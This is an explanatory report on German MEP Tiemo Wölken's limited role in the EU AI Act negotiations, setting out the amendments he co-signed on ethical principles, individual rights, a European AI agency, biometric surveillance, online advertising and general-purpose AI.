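# Tiemo Wölken's role and positions in the EU AI Act negotiations

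## What part did Tiemo Wölken play in the AI Act negotiations?

Tiemo Wölken, a German lawyer and Social Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2016, played a limited part in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He belonged to Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) while the EU was drawing up the law between 2021 and 2024. He signed 165 amendments, all but one of them in JURI on a single day in March 2022, and that September he voted for the opinion that JURI sent to the committees in charge. He did not lead on the law for Parliament or for his political group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). A Spanish colleague, Ibán García del Blanco, led on it in JURI and is named before Wölken on amendments they both signed.

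### Offices and earlier work on AI

Wölken comes from northern Germany, entered local politics there in 2003 and holds a master's degree in international law from the University of Hull. The European Parliament's *Tiemo WÖLKEN* page from spring 2024 lists him as a full member of JURI, of the environment and public health committee (ENVI) and of a subcommittee on public health. He also worked on subjects other than digital law in JURI, where he was a rapporteur, the member who drafts a text, for a report on abusive lawsuits against journalists.

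A shadow rapporteur follows a text for a political group other than the rapporteur's and negotiates on it with the rapporteur. Parltrack's *7 Shadow reports of Tiemo WÖLKEN* lists one file on AI, a report on intellectual property rights and the development of AI that Parliament voted on in October 2020. The other files include patents, carbon removals and health claims on food. Wölken gave his view of the AI report in a statement for the debate, the S&D Group's *Artificial Intelligence needs to protect consumers and human creators*. He distinguished works that people make with the help of AI from works that AI generates on its own, and he wanted full protection for human creators. He argued that data should be "shared and accessible, not owned", so that the technology could develop beyond a handful of large companies.

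Parliament debated two other AI texts alongside that report, one on civil liability and one by García del Blanco on ethics. The AI Act, proposed six months later, was much closer in subject to his text than to Wölken's.

In the same statement, the S&D Group named Wölken as its coordinator in JURI, the member who organises a group's work in a committee and assigns its files. Progressive Governance's *Tiemo Wölken* (2021), a conference biography from June 2021, still described him as the group's legal policy spokesman. A year later he seems to have given up the post. ECPMF's *Tiemo Wölken* (2022), a biography from a press freedom organisation, lists him as coordinator in ENVI and an ordinary member of JURI. ESNS's *Ibán García Del Blanco*, an undated profile written after March 2022, lists García del Blanco as the JURI coordinator. The exact date of the change is unclear, but if Wölken was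 still coordinator when the group chose its lead on the AI Act in JURI, he probably had a say in the choice, though no document shows this.

### What the Commission proposed in 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Its basic idea was to set stricter rules for riskier systems.

The Commission wanted to ban a few practices outright, including the use of systems that distort people's behaviour, subliminally or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also wanted to restrict police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means identifying people live and at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

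Most of the proposal dealt with high-risk systems, which companies could sell only if the systems met strict requirements. The category covered AI used as a safety component of a product, and stand-alone systems in listed areas such as education and recruitment. The requirements concerned the quality of training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone systems, the provider (whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) would check its own compliance, but an outside body would have to take part in checking remote biometric identification systems.

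Certain other systems carried only transparency duties. People would have to know they were dealing with a machine or that a system was trying to read their emotions, and anyone using AI to make a deceptively realistic image or recording would have to disclose it. The Commission relied on voluntary codes of conduct for all remaining AI. This is where the amendments Wölken signed departed most from the proposal. They would have bound every AI system to a set of ethical principles and made the codes mandatory.

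### From the proposal to the final vote

The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led Parliament's work on the law. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. JURI only had to give an opinion, a set of changes it recommended to the lead committees.

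The lead committees can normally ignore such advice, but JURI had the status of an associated committee, which Parliament announced in December 2021. According to estrelladura.eu, the website of a Spanish Socialist member, this gave JURI exclusive competence over four articles of the proposal: Article 13 on transparency, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 52 on further transparency duties and Article 69 on codes of conduct. Under Parliament's rules, the lead committees must accept an associated committee's amendments within its exclusive competence without a vote. JURI's changes to those four articles could therefore enter Parliament's position much more easily than its changes to the rest of the law. Six of the amendments with Wölken's name on them concern Article 69.

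The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) records that JURI appointed Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, on 10 January 2022 to draft the opinion. The committee discussed the file three times between late January and 28 March, and the members' amendments are dated 24 March. On 5 September the committee adopted its opinion, with 154 amendments, by 17 votes to 1. Wölken voted in favour, as did two other Social Democrats, René Repasi and Lara Wolters. García del Blanco does not appear in the roll call. Cornelia Ernst of The Left cast the only vote against.

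That vote is the clearest evidence of Wölken acting alone on the law in 2022, but he was voting for a compromise. For example, he and his co-signatories had wanted the recital on the benefits of AI to add that these depend on developing AI in line with "relevant ethical principles". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose without creating duties.) The committee preferred "relevant general principles", tied to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

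IMCO and LIBE had meanwhile begun their own debate on the draft report by Benifei and Tudorache on 11 May 2022. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, said in the plenary debate a year later that members had submitted 3,300 changes (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note for the negotiators, dates the Council's unanimous position to 6 December 2022 and Parliament's to 14 June 2023. The two sides settled their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations that include the Commission. Agence Europe reported that they reached a provisional deal shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after more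 than 37 hours of talks in the last round. Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024.

### Who negotiated for the Social Democrats

Benifei held the most important S&D position on the law as one of the two lead rapporteurs. The shadow rapporteur in JURI was Ibán García del Blanco. Parltrack's *14 Shadow opinions of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO* lists the committee's AI Act opinion of September 2022. He had the same role on the culture committee's opinion three months earlier. He had also been the group's coordinator in Parliament's special committee on AI, whose mandate ended in March 2022.

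Wölken also took part in the trilogues as Parliament's negotiator for JURI, according to estrelladura.eu. The site had good reason to emphasize the Spanish delegation's work, but its claim is consistent with the office he held.

Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs normally negotiate for Parliament, and Wölken was neither on the AI Act. No known account of the trilogues mentions him. The meetings were held behind closed doors, so he could have attended one, but there is no known evidence that he did.

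Wölken also did not explain or defend the amendments in the main debate on Parliament's position, held in plenary on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament adopted it. He gave no speech and submitted no written statement. Petar Vitanov spoke on behalf of the group, and García del Blanco, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Juan Fernando López Aguilar also spoke for it, while Voss spoke for JURI. Plenary speaking time is scarce and much of it goes to members with a formal role on the file, so Wölken's silence is only weak evidence that he lacked interest in the law.

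### The 165 amendments and their signatories

Parltrack, an independent website that collects data on the European Parliament's work, lists 165 amendments under Wölken's name in *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The code 2021/0106(COD) is the official reference for the AI Act procedure. Of the 165 amendments, 164 date from 24 March 2022 and went to the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). The other, Amendment 3241 on online advertising, went to the Internal Market (IMCO) and Civil Liberties (LIBE) committees on 13 June 2022.

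Wölken tabled 164 amendments in JURI, a large package by the committee's standards. The amendments by JURI's members start at number 310 and his last is number 910, so his account for more than a quarter of the numbers in that range. His amendments run from the first recital to the closing provisions. The count overstates the number of separate ideas, because many of the amendments are tiny, and a long series does little more than replace the Commission or the EU's data protection supervisor with a new European agency in one article after another.

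The 165 amendments Parltrack lists under Wölken's name were not all his work alone, but the list gives no co-signatories. The official document, the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), lists four Social Democrats as signatories of Amendment 310: García del Blanco, Wölken, Repasi and Leitão-Marques. It lists the same four, in the same order, for Amendments 319 and 320. The order is not alphabetical, and García del Blanco, the shadow rapporteur, comes first.

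A co-signature shows that a member was willing to support a text publicly, but not who conceived or wrote it, or how hard each of the four signatories was prepared to fight for it. The shadow rapporteur's office or the group's staff often prepares such a package, and other members then add their names. That plausibly happened here, but nobody has documented it, and Wölken may equally have drafted parts of the package himself.

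There is indirect evidence that the other JURI amendments belong to the same joint package, because they often refer to one another. Several rely on a "new Article 4a" with the ethical principles, and others on a "new Article 6" about AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Some of the cross-references use the wrong numbers. The right to an explanation is listed as Article 70a, but the amendment on codes of conduct calls it "Article New 71". This is most likely because someone wrote the package as a single document, with its own numbering, before it was split into separate amendments. If so, the four probably signed most or all of it together, but this is an inference from the text, and the three amendments above are the only firm cases.

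Committee members proposed five amendments to the first recital alone. The Green member Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the law to be only a minimum framework, Gilles Lebreton and two colleagues wanted to leave member states free to restrict AI that threatened their sovereignty, and Daniel Buda asked for a "harmonised, balanced" text. Emmanuel Maurel added the environment to the interests that the law should protect, as did the four Social Democrats. When two groups of members ask for the same change, neither can take sole credit if it later appears in the law.

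### The link to the 2020 resolution on AI ethics

On 20 October 2020, half a year before the proposal, Parliament adopted a resolution that asked the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. García del Blanco had been its rapporteur. Amendment 326, on the fifth recital, keeps a footnote citing the resolution that was already in the Commission's proposal, so the citation does not prove that the 2022 package builds on the resolution.

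The wording of the amendments is better evidence. Parliament had attached a draft regulation to its resolution, and the draft's title referred to ethical principles for the "development, deployment and use" of AI. In Amendment 310, the four members brought this language into the first recital of the AI Act by replacing "marketing" with "deployment" in the Commission's phrase "development, marketing and use". They also described the whole framework as "based on ethical principles". Both changes recur throughout the package. The central demand is also similar, since both texts apply the principles to AI in general and not only to high-risk systems.

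In the June 2023 plenary debate, García del Blanco described his 2020 ethics resolution as part of the long preparation for the AI Act. Wölken had worked on intellectual property in the 2020 round, so the ethical core of the package more likely came from García del Blanco.

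## What rights and duties did his amendments propose?

The amendments Wölken signed would have placed general duties on the companies and authorities that build or deploy AI in the EU, and given legal rights to the people affected by it. The Commission's proposal gave individuals no way to complain about a system or get an explanation of a decision.

The amendments place most of the duties on developers (their term for providers) and on deployers, who put a system into operation. Users are a separate group, although an employer that buys a finished system could plausibly be a deployer or a user.

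### Nine principles for every AI system

Amendment 502 is the foundation of the package. It would have added an Article 4a to the law, obliging everyone to develop, deploy and use AI in full respect of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and according to nine principles. In the European Parliament's published text of the amendments, these are:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency
- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions about a system and it never overrides their autonomy
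- safety, accuracy, reliability and robustness
- privacy
- data governance, meaning the quality and integrity of data
- traceability, auditability, explainability and accountability
- non-discrimination and diversity, with input from relevant stakeholders
- environmental sustainability, including the use of natural resources
- social responsibility, including effects on inequality and democracy

The principles of privacy and non-discrimination largely repeat duties that companies already had under other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Environmental sustainability and social responsibility go further, since a developer would have had to minimise its system's environmental footprint and negative impact on society. It is hard to tell when a company has done enough of either. The four Social Democrats left much of that judgement to the European standards bodies,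 which would have had to treat the principles as objectives when writing technical standards for AI.

The amendments did provide for authorities to enforce the principles. When a national authority restricts or withdraws a system, it has to tell the Commission and the other member states why, and Amendment 852 added a breach of Article 4a to the possible reasons. Companies could probably have been fined for a breach too, because Article 4a would have come under the general fine in the Commission's proposal. That fine was up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and it covered every obligation in the law except the bans and the data rules, which had a higher limit.

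The Green member Lagodinsky proposed his own Article 4a with principles for all AI systems, so the idea had support outside the S&D. His version had no environmental principle, but it was stricter in that it would have required providers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### Training, self-assessment and codes of conduct

Three further duties would have required companies to apply the principles in their daily work. The simplest, AI literacy (Amendment 505, a new Article 4b), would have required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, taking into account each person's education and experience, the setting in which the system operates and the people it affects. The training would have covered the basics of how AI systems work, their risks and benefits, and how likely and severe any harm might be. The EU and the member states would also have had to promote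 AI literacy more widely.

The amendment defines a "sufficient" level of AI literacy as one that helps people comply with the law and benefit from trustworthy AI. It sets no training hours and requires no certificate, so companies get little guidance. The members repeated the duty in five other articles, and Amendment 609 would have made AI literacy for deployers and users part of the risk management for high-risk systems. Amendment 341, a recital on Parltrack's list, gives the broader aim that citizens should have the critical skills to recognise harmful or manipulative uses of AI, so that society can keep democratic control over it.

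Amendment 576 (a new Article 6a) would have made deployers check for themselves whether their system fell under the law's bans or counted as high-risk. A deployer would have had to:

- describe the system, its purpose, the people it may affect and how much control humans have over its results
- analyse the social and economic risks and benefits of using it
- assess possible harm to health, safety, the environment, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law
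- set out what it had done to reduce the risks

The assessment of harm covered whether the people affected could opt out, whether the result was reversible, and whether those people were in a weak position relative to the deployer, for example because of their age or economic circumstances.

Lagodinsky proposed a similar check but assigned it to the provider. Either choice is defensible, since the provider knows how the system works and the deployer knows how it is being used. The Social Democrats' choice of the deployer fits their concern with how people use a system as well as what its maker intended. The same concern appears in their Amendment 478, which replaced "intended purpose" with "purpose" and was meant to apply throughout the law.

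Nobody would have had to approve the self-assessment. The deployer would have kept it on file for the national authorities and corrected any breach it found. A deployer that wrongly judged its system harmless could therefore have kept using it until an authority asked to see the file.

The codes of conduct were the most ambitious of the three duties. The Commission wanted to encourage companies to apply some of the high-risk requirements voluntarily to other systems. Amendment 864 kept this, but would also have required every developer and deployer to draw up a code showing how it complied with the nine principles. Amendment 871 would have required each to name at least one person to monitor the code and answer questions from users and authorities, rather like a data protection officer.

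The requirements for the code's content were much weaker than the duty to have one. Under Amendment 866, companies would have had to "pay attention" to gender equality, "reflect on" the need for diverse development teams and "take stock of" the EU's climate commitments. A company could have done all of this on paper without changing its product. The "trustworthy AI technology assessment" that Article 4a required after the code might have put more pressure on companies, but the article does not set out what it involves. Deployers could have reused their self-assessment for this step.

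### What a rejected job applicant could have done

To illustrate the rights, suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job and an AI system ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects everyone else, including a woman ranked 85th.

The Commission already counted recruitment systems as high-risk, but other members of JURI disagreed. Karen Melchior and Yana Toom, two liberals, wanted to ban AI in recruitment because it reproduces existing inequalities (Amendment 548). Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wanted to exempt systems that only make recommendations for a human to decide on (Amendment 575), which might well have freed this ranking system from the high-risk rules. The Social Democrats kept the Commission's classification and added rights for the applicant.

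Under Amendment 646, a rejected job applicant would have had a right to know that the company had based its decision on an AI system's output. The right applies to decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects, and losing a chance at a job would very likely qualify. The amendment does not specify who must inform the applicant, but it would presumably be the employer.

**Explanation.** She could then have asked the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation (Amendment 882, a new Article 70a). It had to cover the system's logic, the main factors and their relative weight, and the input data about her. If a main factor was an inference, the explanation also had to describe that inference in simple terms. For instance, she might have learned that the system had detected a two-year gap in her CV and inferred that she was likely to leave the job early.

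Oddly, the explanation had to come with the decision for systems that are not high-risk, but for high-risk systems like this one she had to ask for it. The amendment sets no deadline for the answer.

**Objection.** Article 4a also included a right to object to a decision that an AI system made alone or that relied "to a significant degree" on its output. The GDPR already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, but an employer could argue that the restriction did not apply because a recruiter had made the decision. The wider wording would have closed that gap. However, Article 4a did not specify what the employer must do after an objection. Melchior and Toom's more specific Amendment 718 would have let the affected person ask a human to reconsider the decision.

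**Complaint.** Suppose she now suspects that the system puts women at a disadvantage because they take more parental leave and have more gaps in their CVs. Under Amendment 884 (Article 70b), she could have complained to a supervisory authority, in particular one where she lives or works or where the harm took place. She would have had a right to be heard. The authority would have had to send her a preliminary response with its planned measures within three months of the complaint, and a decision within six.

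Amendment 885 (Article 70c) would have let the applicant take the authority to court if it missed either deadline, or if she wanted to challenge a binding decision that concerned her. It would not have given her a right to sue the employer. Lagodinsky's Amendment 861 would have let consumers and end-users claim compensation from providers and users of AI. The Social Democrats' articles on remedies have no equivalent, so the applicant would have needed another law, such as the law on discrimination at work, to get money from the company.

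**Representation.** Amendment 886 (Article 70d) would have let a rejected applicant hand the request for an explanation, the complaint and the court case to a non-profit organisation active in the field. The organisation could also have complained and gone to court without a client. This could matter a lot in discrimination cases, because an applicant sees only her own result, while a pattern shows only across many applicants. But the organisation could not have demanded explanations without a client, even though these would often be the best evidence.

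**Collective action.** Amendment 887 (Article 70e) would have added the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue companies on behalf of groups of consumers. This would probably have helped the job applicant least, because someone applying for a job is not normally acting as a consumer. It would be much better suited to bank customers whom a faulty system has refused credit, for example.

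The MEPs also proposed extending the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the AI Act (Amendment 859). In a recital (Amendment 377), they called for trade unions to have access to the documentation on any AI system used at their members' workplace, but a recital alone would not have obliged employers to provide it.

### Wölken's separate version of the right to an explanation

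Wölken signed Amendment 882 alone. García del Blanco and Repasi tabled their own version, Amendment 883, which has the same wording apart from one additional exception.

Wölken's version of the right to an explanation would not apply where EU or national law restricts it and provides other suitable safeguards, or where the person has freely and explicitly agreed not to receive an explanation. Such consent would be hard to call free if an employer required it from job applicants before considering them.

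His two colleagues would also have excluded systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate and prosecute "criminal offences or other unlawful behaviour". The words "other unlawful behaviour" make this exception very broad. It could cover the police and also a welfare office that uses AI to look for benefit fraud. If that office stopped someone's benefits, she would have had no right to an explanation under the colleagues' version. Wölken's version would have given her that right unless a specific law replaced it with another safeguard.

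Neither amendment has a written justification. The most likely reason for the split is that Wölken objected to the law enforcement exception, since that is the only difference between the two texts. If so, the split is the best evidence in the package that he held a position of his own and not just his group's.

Wölken also did not sign Amendment 635, in which García del Blanco, Repasi and Leitão-Marques wanted technical documentation not to "unduly" compromise trade secrets and intellectual property. Not signing would fit his earlier preference for accessible data, but it is weaker evidence of his position than an amendment of his own.

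### A European Agency for Data and AI

The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body made up of the national supervisory authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Commission would have chaired it, set its agenda and provided its staff support.

Wölken and his colleagues wanted to replace the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board with a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence. Their proposals for the agency are among Amendments 779 to 820, which also include proposals by other members. The agency would have had an elected chair, its own secretariat and a duty to act independently. The Commission would have kept a seat on the agency's board, alongside the national authorities, the data protection supervisor and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. A permanent group of outside experts would have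 represented AI companies, consumers, trade unions and academics, among others.

Much of the agency's work would still have been advisory. It would have written guidelines on the self-assessment and the codes of conduct, helped small companies comply, reviewed complaints and serious incidents every year, and run the public database of high-risk systems. Its remit would also have covered EU data law.

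The agency's biggest power would have been to settle disagreements between member states. Under the Commission's proposal, if one member state took an AI system off its market and another objected, the Commission had nine months to decide whether the measure was justified. Amendment 854 gave this decision to the agency and cut the time to six months. If the agency found the measure justified, every other member state would have had to make sure the system left its market too. The agency would also have supervised the EU's own institutions and could have fined them.

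National authorities would have remained the main enforcers against private companies. The rejected applicant could have turned to the agency if her national authority failed to enforce her rights, or if the ranking system was used in several countries (Amendment 791). But the agency would only have been a "contact point" for her, and the amendment gives it no power to overrule the national authority.

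The articles on the agency would give it "sufficient resources" but don't set its budget, staff numbers or seat, which tend to be the hardest questions when the EU creates an agency. Emmanuel Maurel proposed a more modest solution: keep the Board, but give it enough qualified staff and rules to protect its independence.

### Room for stricter national rules

A central purpose of the AI Act was to set the same rules across the EU market. The Social Democrats kept this aim but wanted an exception for transparency. Amendment 671 would have let member states go beyond the transparency requirements in Article 13, for high-risk systems or for all AI systems, as long as their measures did not contradict the Act or endanger its uniform application. A recital in Amendment 339 extends the idea to human oversight.

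Germany, for example, could then have required employers to give job applicants more information than the Act required. How much more is unclear, because almost any extra national duty makes the rules less uniform, and a company could have challenged it on that ground. This would have given member states less freedom to add rules than the minimum framework Lagodinsky wanted.

### The case for lighter duties

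Voss, who drafted JURI's opinion, argued against heavy regulation in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023. According to the European Parliament's record, he said the Commission had originally promised an "ecosystem of excellence" as well as an "ecosystem of trust", but only trust was left, along with many proposals driven by fear. He asked how Europe was supposed to catch up with the world's leaders in AI this way. He wanted negotiators to remove overlaps with other digital laws, make sure the same rules really applied across the EU, and create more exemptions for small companies and start-ups.

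Voss was discussing Parliament's position as a whole, nearly fifteen months after the amendments, so he was not responding to Wölken. But all three demands apply to the package.

The most serious problem is the burden on small companies. Two people developing an app that sorts holiday photos would have had to write a code of conduct, name someone responsible for it, complete a trustworthy AI technology assessment and ensure their own AI literacy, although their app can do very little harm. The amendments offered such companies guidance and let industry associations write codes for them, but did not exempt them.

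The amendments can also fairly be criticized for overlapping with data protection law. The GDPR already contained a similar right to object, and many deployers would have had to write a self-assessment as well as the impact assessment already required for risky uses of personal data. Lagodinsky had addressed the overlap between assessments in his own proposal, which would have had deployers carry out a fundamental rights assessment together with the existing one. The freedom to adopt stricter national rules on transparency directly conflicts with Voss's demand for uniformity.

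The cost argument is much weaker against the individual rights. The rights to an explanation and to notice apply only to decisions with serious consequences, and a company that cannot explain why it rejected someone for a job or a loan arguably should not use the system for that purpose.

Wölken is not known to have replied publicly to these objections. Benifei, the Social Democrats' lead negotiator, defended part of the same agenda in the June 2023 debate. He counted the rights to an explanation, to a judicial remedy and to collective representation among Parliament's improvements to the law, and said that many who had once warned that rules would slow innovation now agreed that rules were necessary. But he was defending rights for individuals and rules in general. On codes of conduct for low-risk AI, he had been closer to the Commission than to Wölken. His JURI amendment 865 kept the codes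 voluntary and limited them to data, transparency, accuracy and security.

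## What did he propose on biometric surveillance, online advertising and general-purpose AI?

The amendments Wölken signed on biometric surveillance and general-purpose AI were more cautious than those on ethical principles and individual rights. They left the Commission's ban on live facial recognition almost unchanged. They would have required developers of general-purpose AI to share information, but not to test their systems for risks. An amendment he signed on advertising went much further and would have classified every AI system that delivers online ads as high-risk.

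### The Commission's ban on live identification

The Commission wanted to stop the police, as a rule, from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, for example by connecting railway station cameras to software that compares every passenger's face with a database of wanted people.

The police could use such a system for only three purposes: to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to people's lives or safety; and to find suspects in serious criminal cases. A court or an independent authority would normally have had to approve each use in advance, and member states would have had to allow these uses in their national law.

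The ban did not apply to private companies, or to police who run recorded footage through the same software a day later. Benifei criticised both gaps and the exceptions at an event in Parliament. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who campaigned for a wider ban, described the event in his press release *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

None of the amendments on Parltrack's list rewrites the ban or removes an exception. This may be because LIBE shared the lead on the law and JURI had no special say over the article on bans. JURI's members could still propose changes to that article, as Melchior and Toom did on recruitment.

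### Changes around the edges of the ban

Amendment 490 would have extended the term "publicly accessible space" to cover virtual places as well as physical ones. Since the ban depends on that term, the police probably could not have run live facial recognition on a public video stream, for example. The change was incomplete because the package did not amend a recital in the Commission's proposal that excludes online spaces.

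Lagodinsky tried to widen the ban much more by redefining "real-time". In the European Parliament's text of the amendments, his definition covers identification "on a continuous or large-scale basis" that is not limited to a particular past incident. This could have stopped police from searching a month of station recordings for anyone on a watchlist.

Amendment 491 defines social scoring as evaluating or categorising citizens based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The Commission wanted to ban public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness if this led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. The definition is broad enough to include a school report, but the Commission's conditions would still have limited the ban, so the amendment's practical effect is hard to see. The word "citizens" might even have caused trouble by seeming to exclude foreigners.

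Amendment 558 would have made clear that a practice the AI Act does not ban can still be illegal under other EU or national laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. A police force that met every condition for an exception could still have lost in court under one of those laws.

The Commission had already proposed that two people confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Amendment 685 would have required them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". This rule also covered recorded footage, so it would have helped people whom the ban did not protect. The amendment concerned Article 14, over which JURI had exclusive competence, so it had a better chance than the other biometric amendments of entering Parliament's position.

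The amendments Wölken signed made only small changes to the Commission's proposed rule on emotion recognition and systems that sort people by bodily features. The rule would have required anyone using such a system to tell the people exposed to it, except when the police used lawful sorting systems to fight crime. Amendment 759 added requirements on the timing and clarity of this notice, and Amendment 415, a recital, added that it should include a disclaimer. Benifei wanted users to get people's consent first (Amendment 751), while Melchior, Toom and Svenja Hahn, another liberal, wanted to remove the police exception (Amendment 750).

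### Foreign police forces and EU databases

The Commission's proposal did not apply to authorities outside the EU or to international organisations when they used AI under an agreement on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state. A European police force could have got around the law by asking a foreign partner to use a system that the force was not allowed to use itself.

Amendment 454 would have kept the exemption but barred EU and national authorities from obtaining or using a prohibited or restricted AI system under such an agreement, unless the foreign partner had adopted similar safeguards. But the amendment mentions only the system, not its results. If the partner ran the search and sent back a name, the European police could have argued that they had not used the system.

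Other members took clearer positions. Lagodinsky wanted the AI Act to apply to foreign authorities precisely when they cooperated with the EU (Amendment 456). Złotowski wanted to extend the exemption to border checks, asylum and immigration (Amendment 455). In the lead committees, Benifei and other Social Democrats proposed deleting the exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023). Repasi and Leitão-Marques, who had signed the milder JURI amendment with Wölken, also signed the proposal to delete the exemption, but Wölken did not.

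Amendment 910 concerns the EU's large databases on borders, visas and asylum. The Commission wanted to exempt AI components that were part of these databases before a cut-off date, unless a later change in the law significantly altered their design or intended purpose. At the event, Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, called this exemption a loophole and wanted to delete it.

Wölken's aim is less clear. Parltrack's entry repeats the Commission's wording, and its list does not mark deletions, so Amendment 910 may have removed the whole exemption or only the word "intended", which the package would also have removed elsewhere. The smaller change is more likely, and it would have left the exemption almost intact.

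### The biometric votes of June 2023

Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group to which Voss belongs, tried and failed to allow live facial recognition in cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, members then adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position included a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public.

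Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) reports that a proposal to ban automated behavioural surveillance, which looks for certain kinds of behaviour rather than a particular person, failed by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. The totals do not show how Wölken voted on either question.

Breyer argued that these technologies produce false alarm rates of up to 99%. Even a fairly accurate system can reach that figure because wanted people are rare. If ten of the 100,000 people passing through a station are wanted, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. The trained reviewers in Amendment 685 could catch many of these mistakes.

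They could not answer Breyer's other, stronger argument that the system has to scan everyone to find one person. Vestager, for the Commission, accepted that risk in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children, as long as the police worked within "strict guardrails". The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether rare successes justify watching everyone, which better software would not settle.

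Breyer's press release on the earlier event names eight members who supported a strong ban in a speech or statement. They include the Social Democrats Benifei, Vitanov and Sippel, but not Wölken. He may have been one of the event's ten hosts, since the press release does not list them all.

### Online advertising as a high-risk use

Amendment 3241 is the only one of Wölken's 165 amendments that would have added a new kind of system to the list of high-risk uses. It would have created a category called "Others" with a single entry, AI for "the delivery of online advertising to internet users".

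The European Parliament's voting list names 13 signatories, with Leitão-Marques first and Wölken third. Eleven were Social Democrats, including Paul Tang, Sippel and Repasi. The other two were Martin Schirdewan of The Left and the liberal Melchior. Neither Benifei nor García del Blanco signed it, which suggests it was the project of some interested members rather than part of the S&D's main negotiating line.

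When someone opens a web page, advertising software often predicts which ad they are most likely to click on and displays it within a fraction of a second. Under the amendment, a company that supplied such a system would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including human oversight.

The voting list gives no reasons for the amendment, but a good argument for it is that advertising systems can influence who hears about a job or a flat. A system might learn that men click on advertisements for engineering jobs more often and stop showing them to women, even if the employer never asked it to. Unlike a rejected applicant, a woman who never saw the advertisement would not know that she had anything to complain about.

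The wording goes far beyond such cases, though. It covers ads for hiking boots as well as jobs, and does not distinguish between ads based on browsing history and ads matched to the content of the page. Nobody could check each ad before it appeared, so human oversight would have meant monitoring the system as a whole. An entry limited to ads for jobs, housing, credit and politics would have dealt with the most serious risks at a much lower cost.

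The lead committees may never have voted separately on Amendment 3241. Under the draft list of 8 May 2023, it would lapse if they adopted compromise amendment 10, a negotiated text covering the same part of the law.

### Labels for generated content

Amendment 752 would have extended the Commission's disclosure rule for deepfakes, which covered images, audio and video, to include text and scripts. The disclosure would have had to be clear and visible and name the person or organisation that generated or manipulated the content.

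It is unclear how much text this would have covered. A fake letter from a minister would probably have needed a label, since readers would take it for a real one, but an ordinary, accurate news article drafted with AI might not have. Benifei and Złotowski also proposed the extension to text.

The duty to give a name would have made it easier to hold people responsible for fakes, but it could also have exposed satirists and activists who had good reasons to stay anonymous. They would have had to rely on an exception for freedom of expression, which the Commission had proposed and the Social Democrats kept.

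Wölken, García del Blanco and Repasi also wanted to exempt evidently artistic, creative or fictional works and to remove the Commission's exception for the police (Amendment 758). Melchior, Hahn and Toom wanted to remove the police exception too, arguing that the police could use a deepfake to manipulate a suspect into a false confession.

Amendment 759 would have required that people receive this information no later than when they first encountered the system or the content, in a form accessible to children, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. Where possible, they would also have had a way to flag the content.

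### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, which can be used for many tasks. This was a serious gap, because the proposal classified systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose. A company could build a language model that writes poems, summarises contracts and ranks job applicants, and plausibly claim that it was not intended for recruitment.

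The Social Democrats wanted to divide responsibility for general-purpose AI. Under Amendment 467, whoever adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose would have counted as its developer. A start-up that turned a language model into a tool for ranking applicants, for example, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

The start-up would need help from the company that built the model, since it would otherwise know little about the training data or the model's weaknesses. Amendment 760 therefore required the original developer to supply the information that deployers and users needed to comply with the law, and to register the system in the EU's public database.

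Under Amendment 395, the matching recital, the information should let deployers test the system's performance and examine its data and usage. But the recital limits the duty to systems with possible high-risk uses that the developer has not forbidden, while Amendment 760 contains no such limit. If a court had followed the recital, a company might have escaped the duty by banning its system's use in recruitment in the terms of use, whether or not it enforced the ban.

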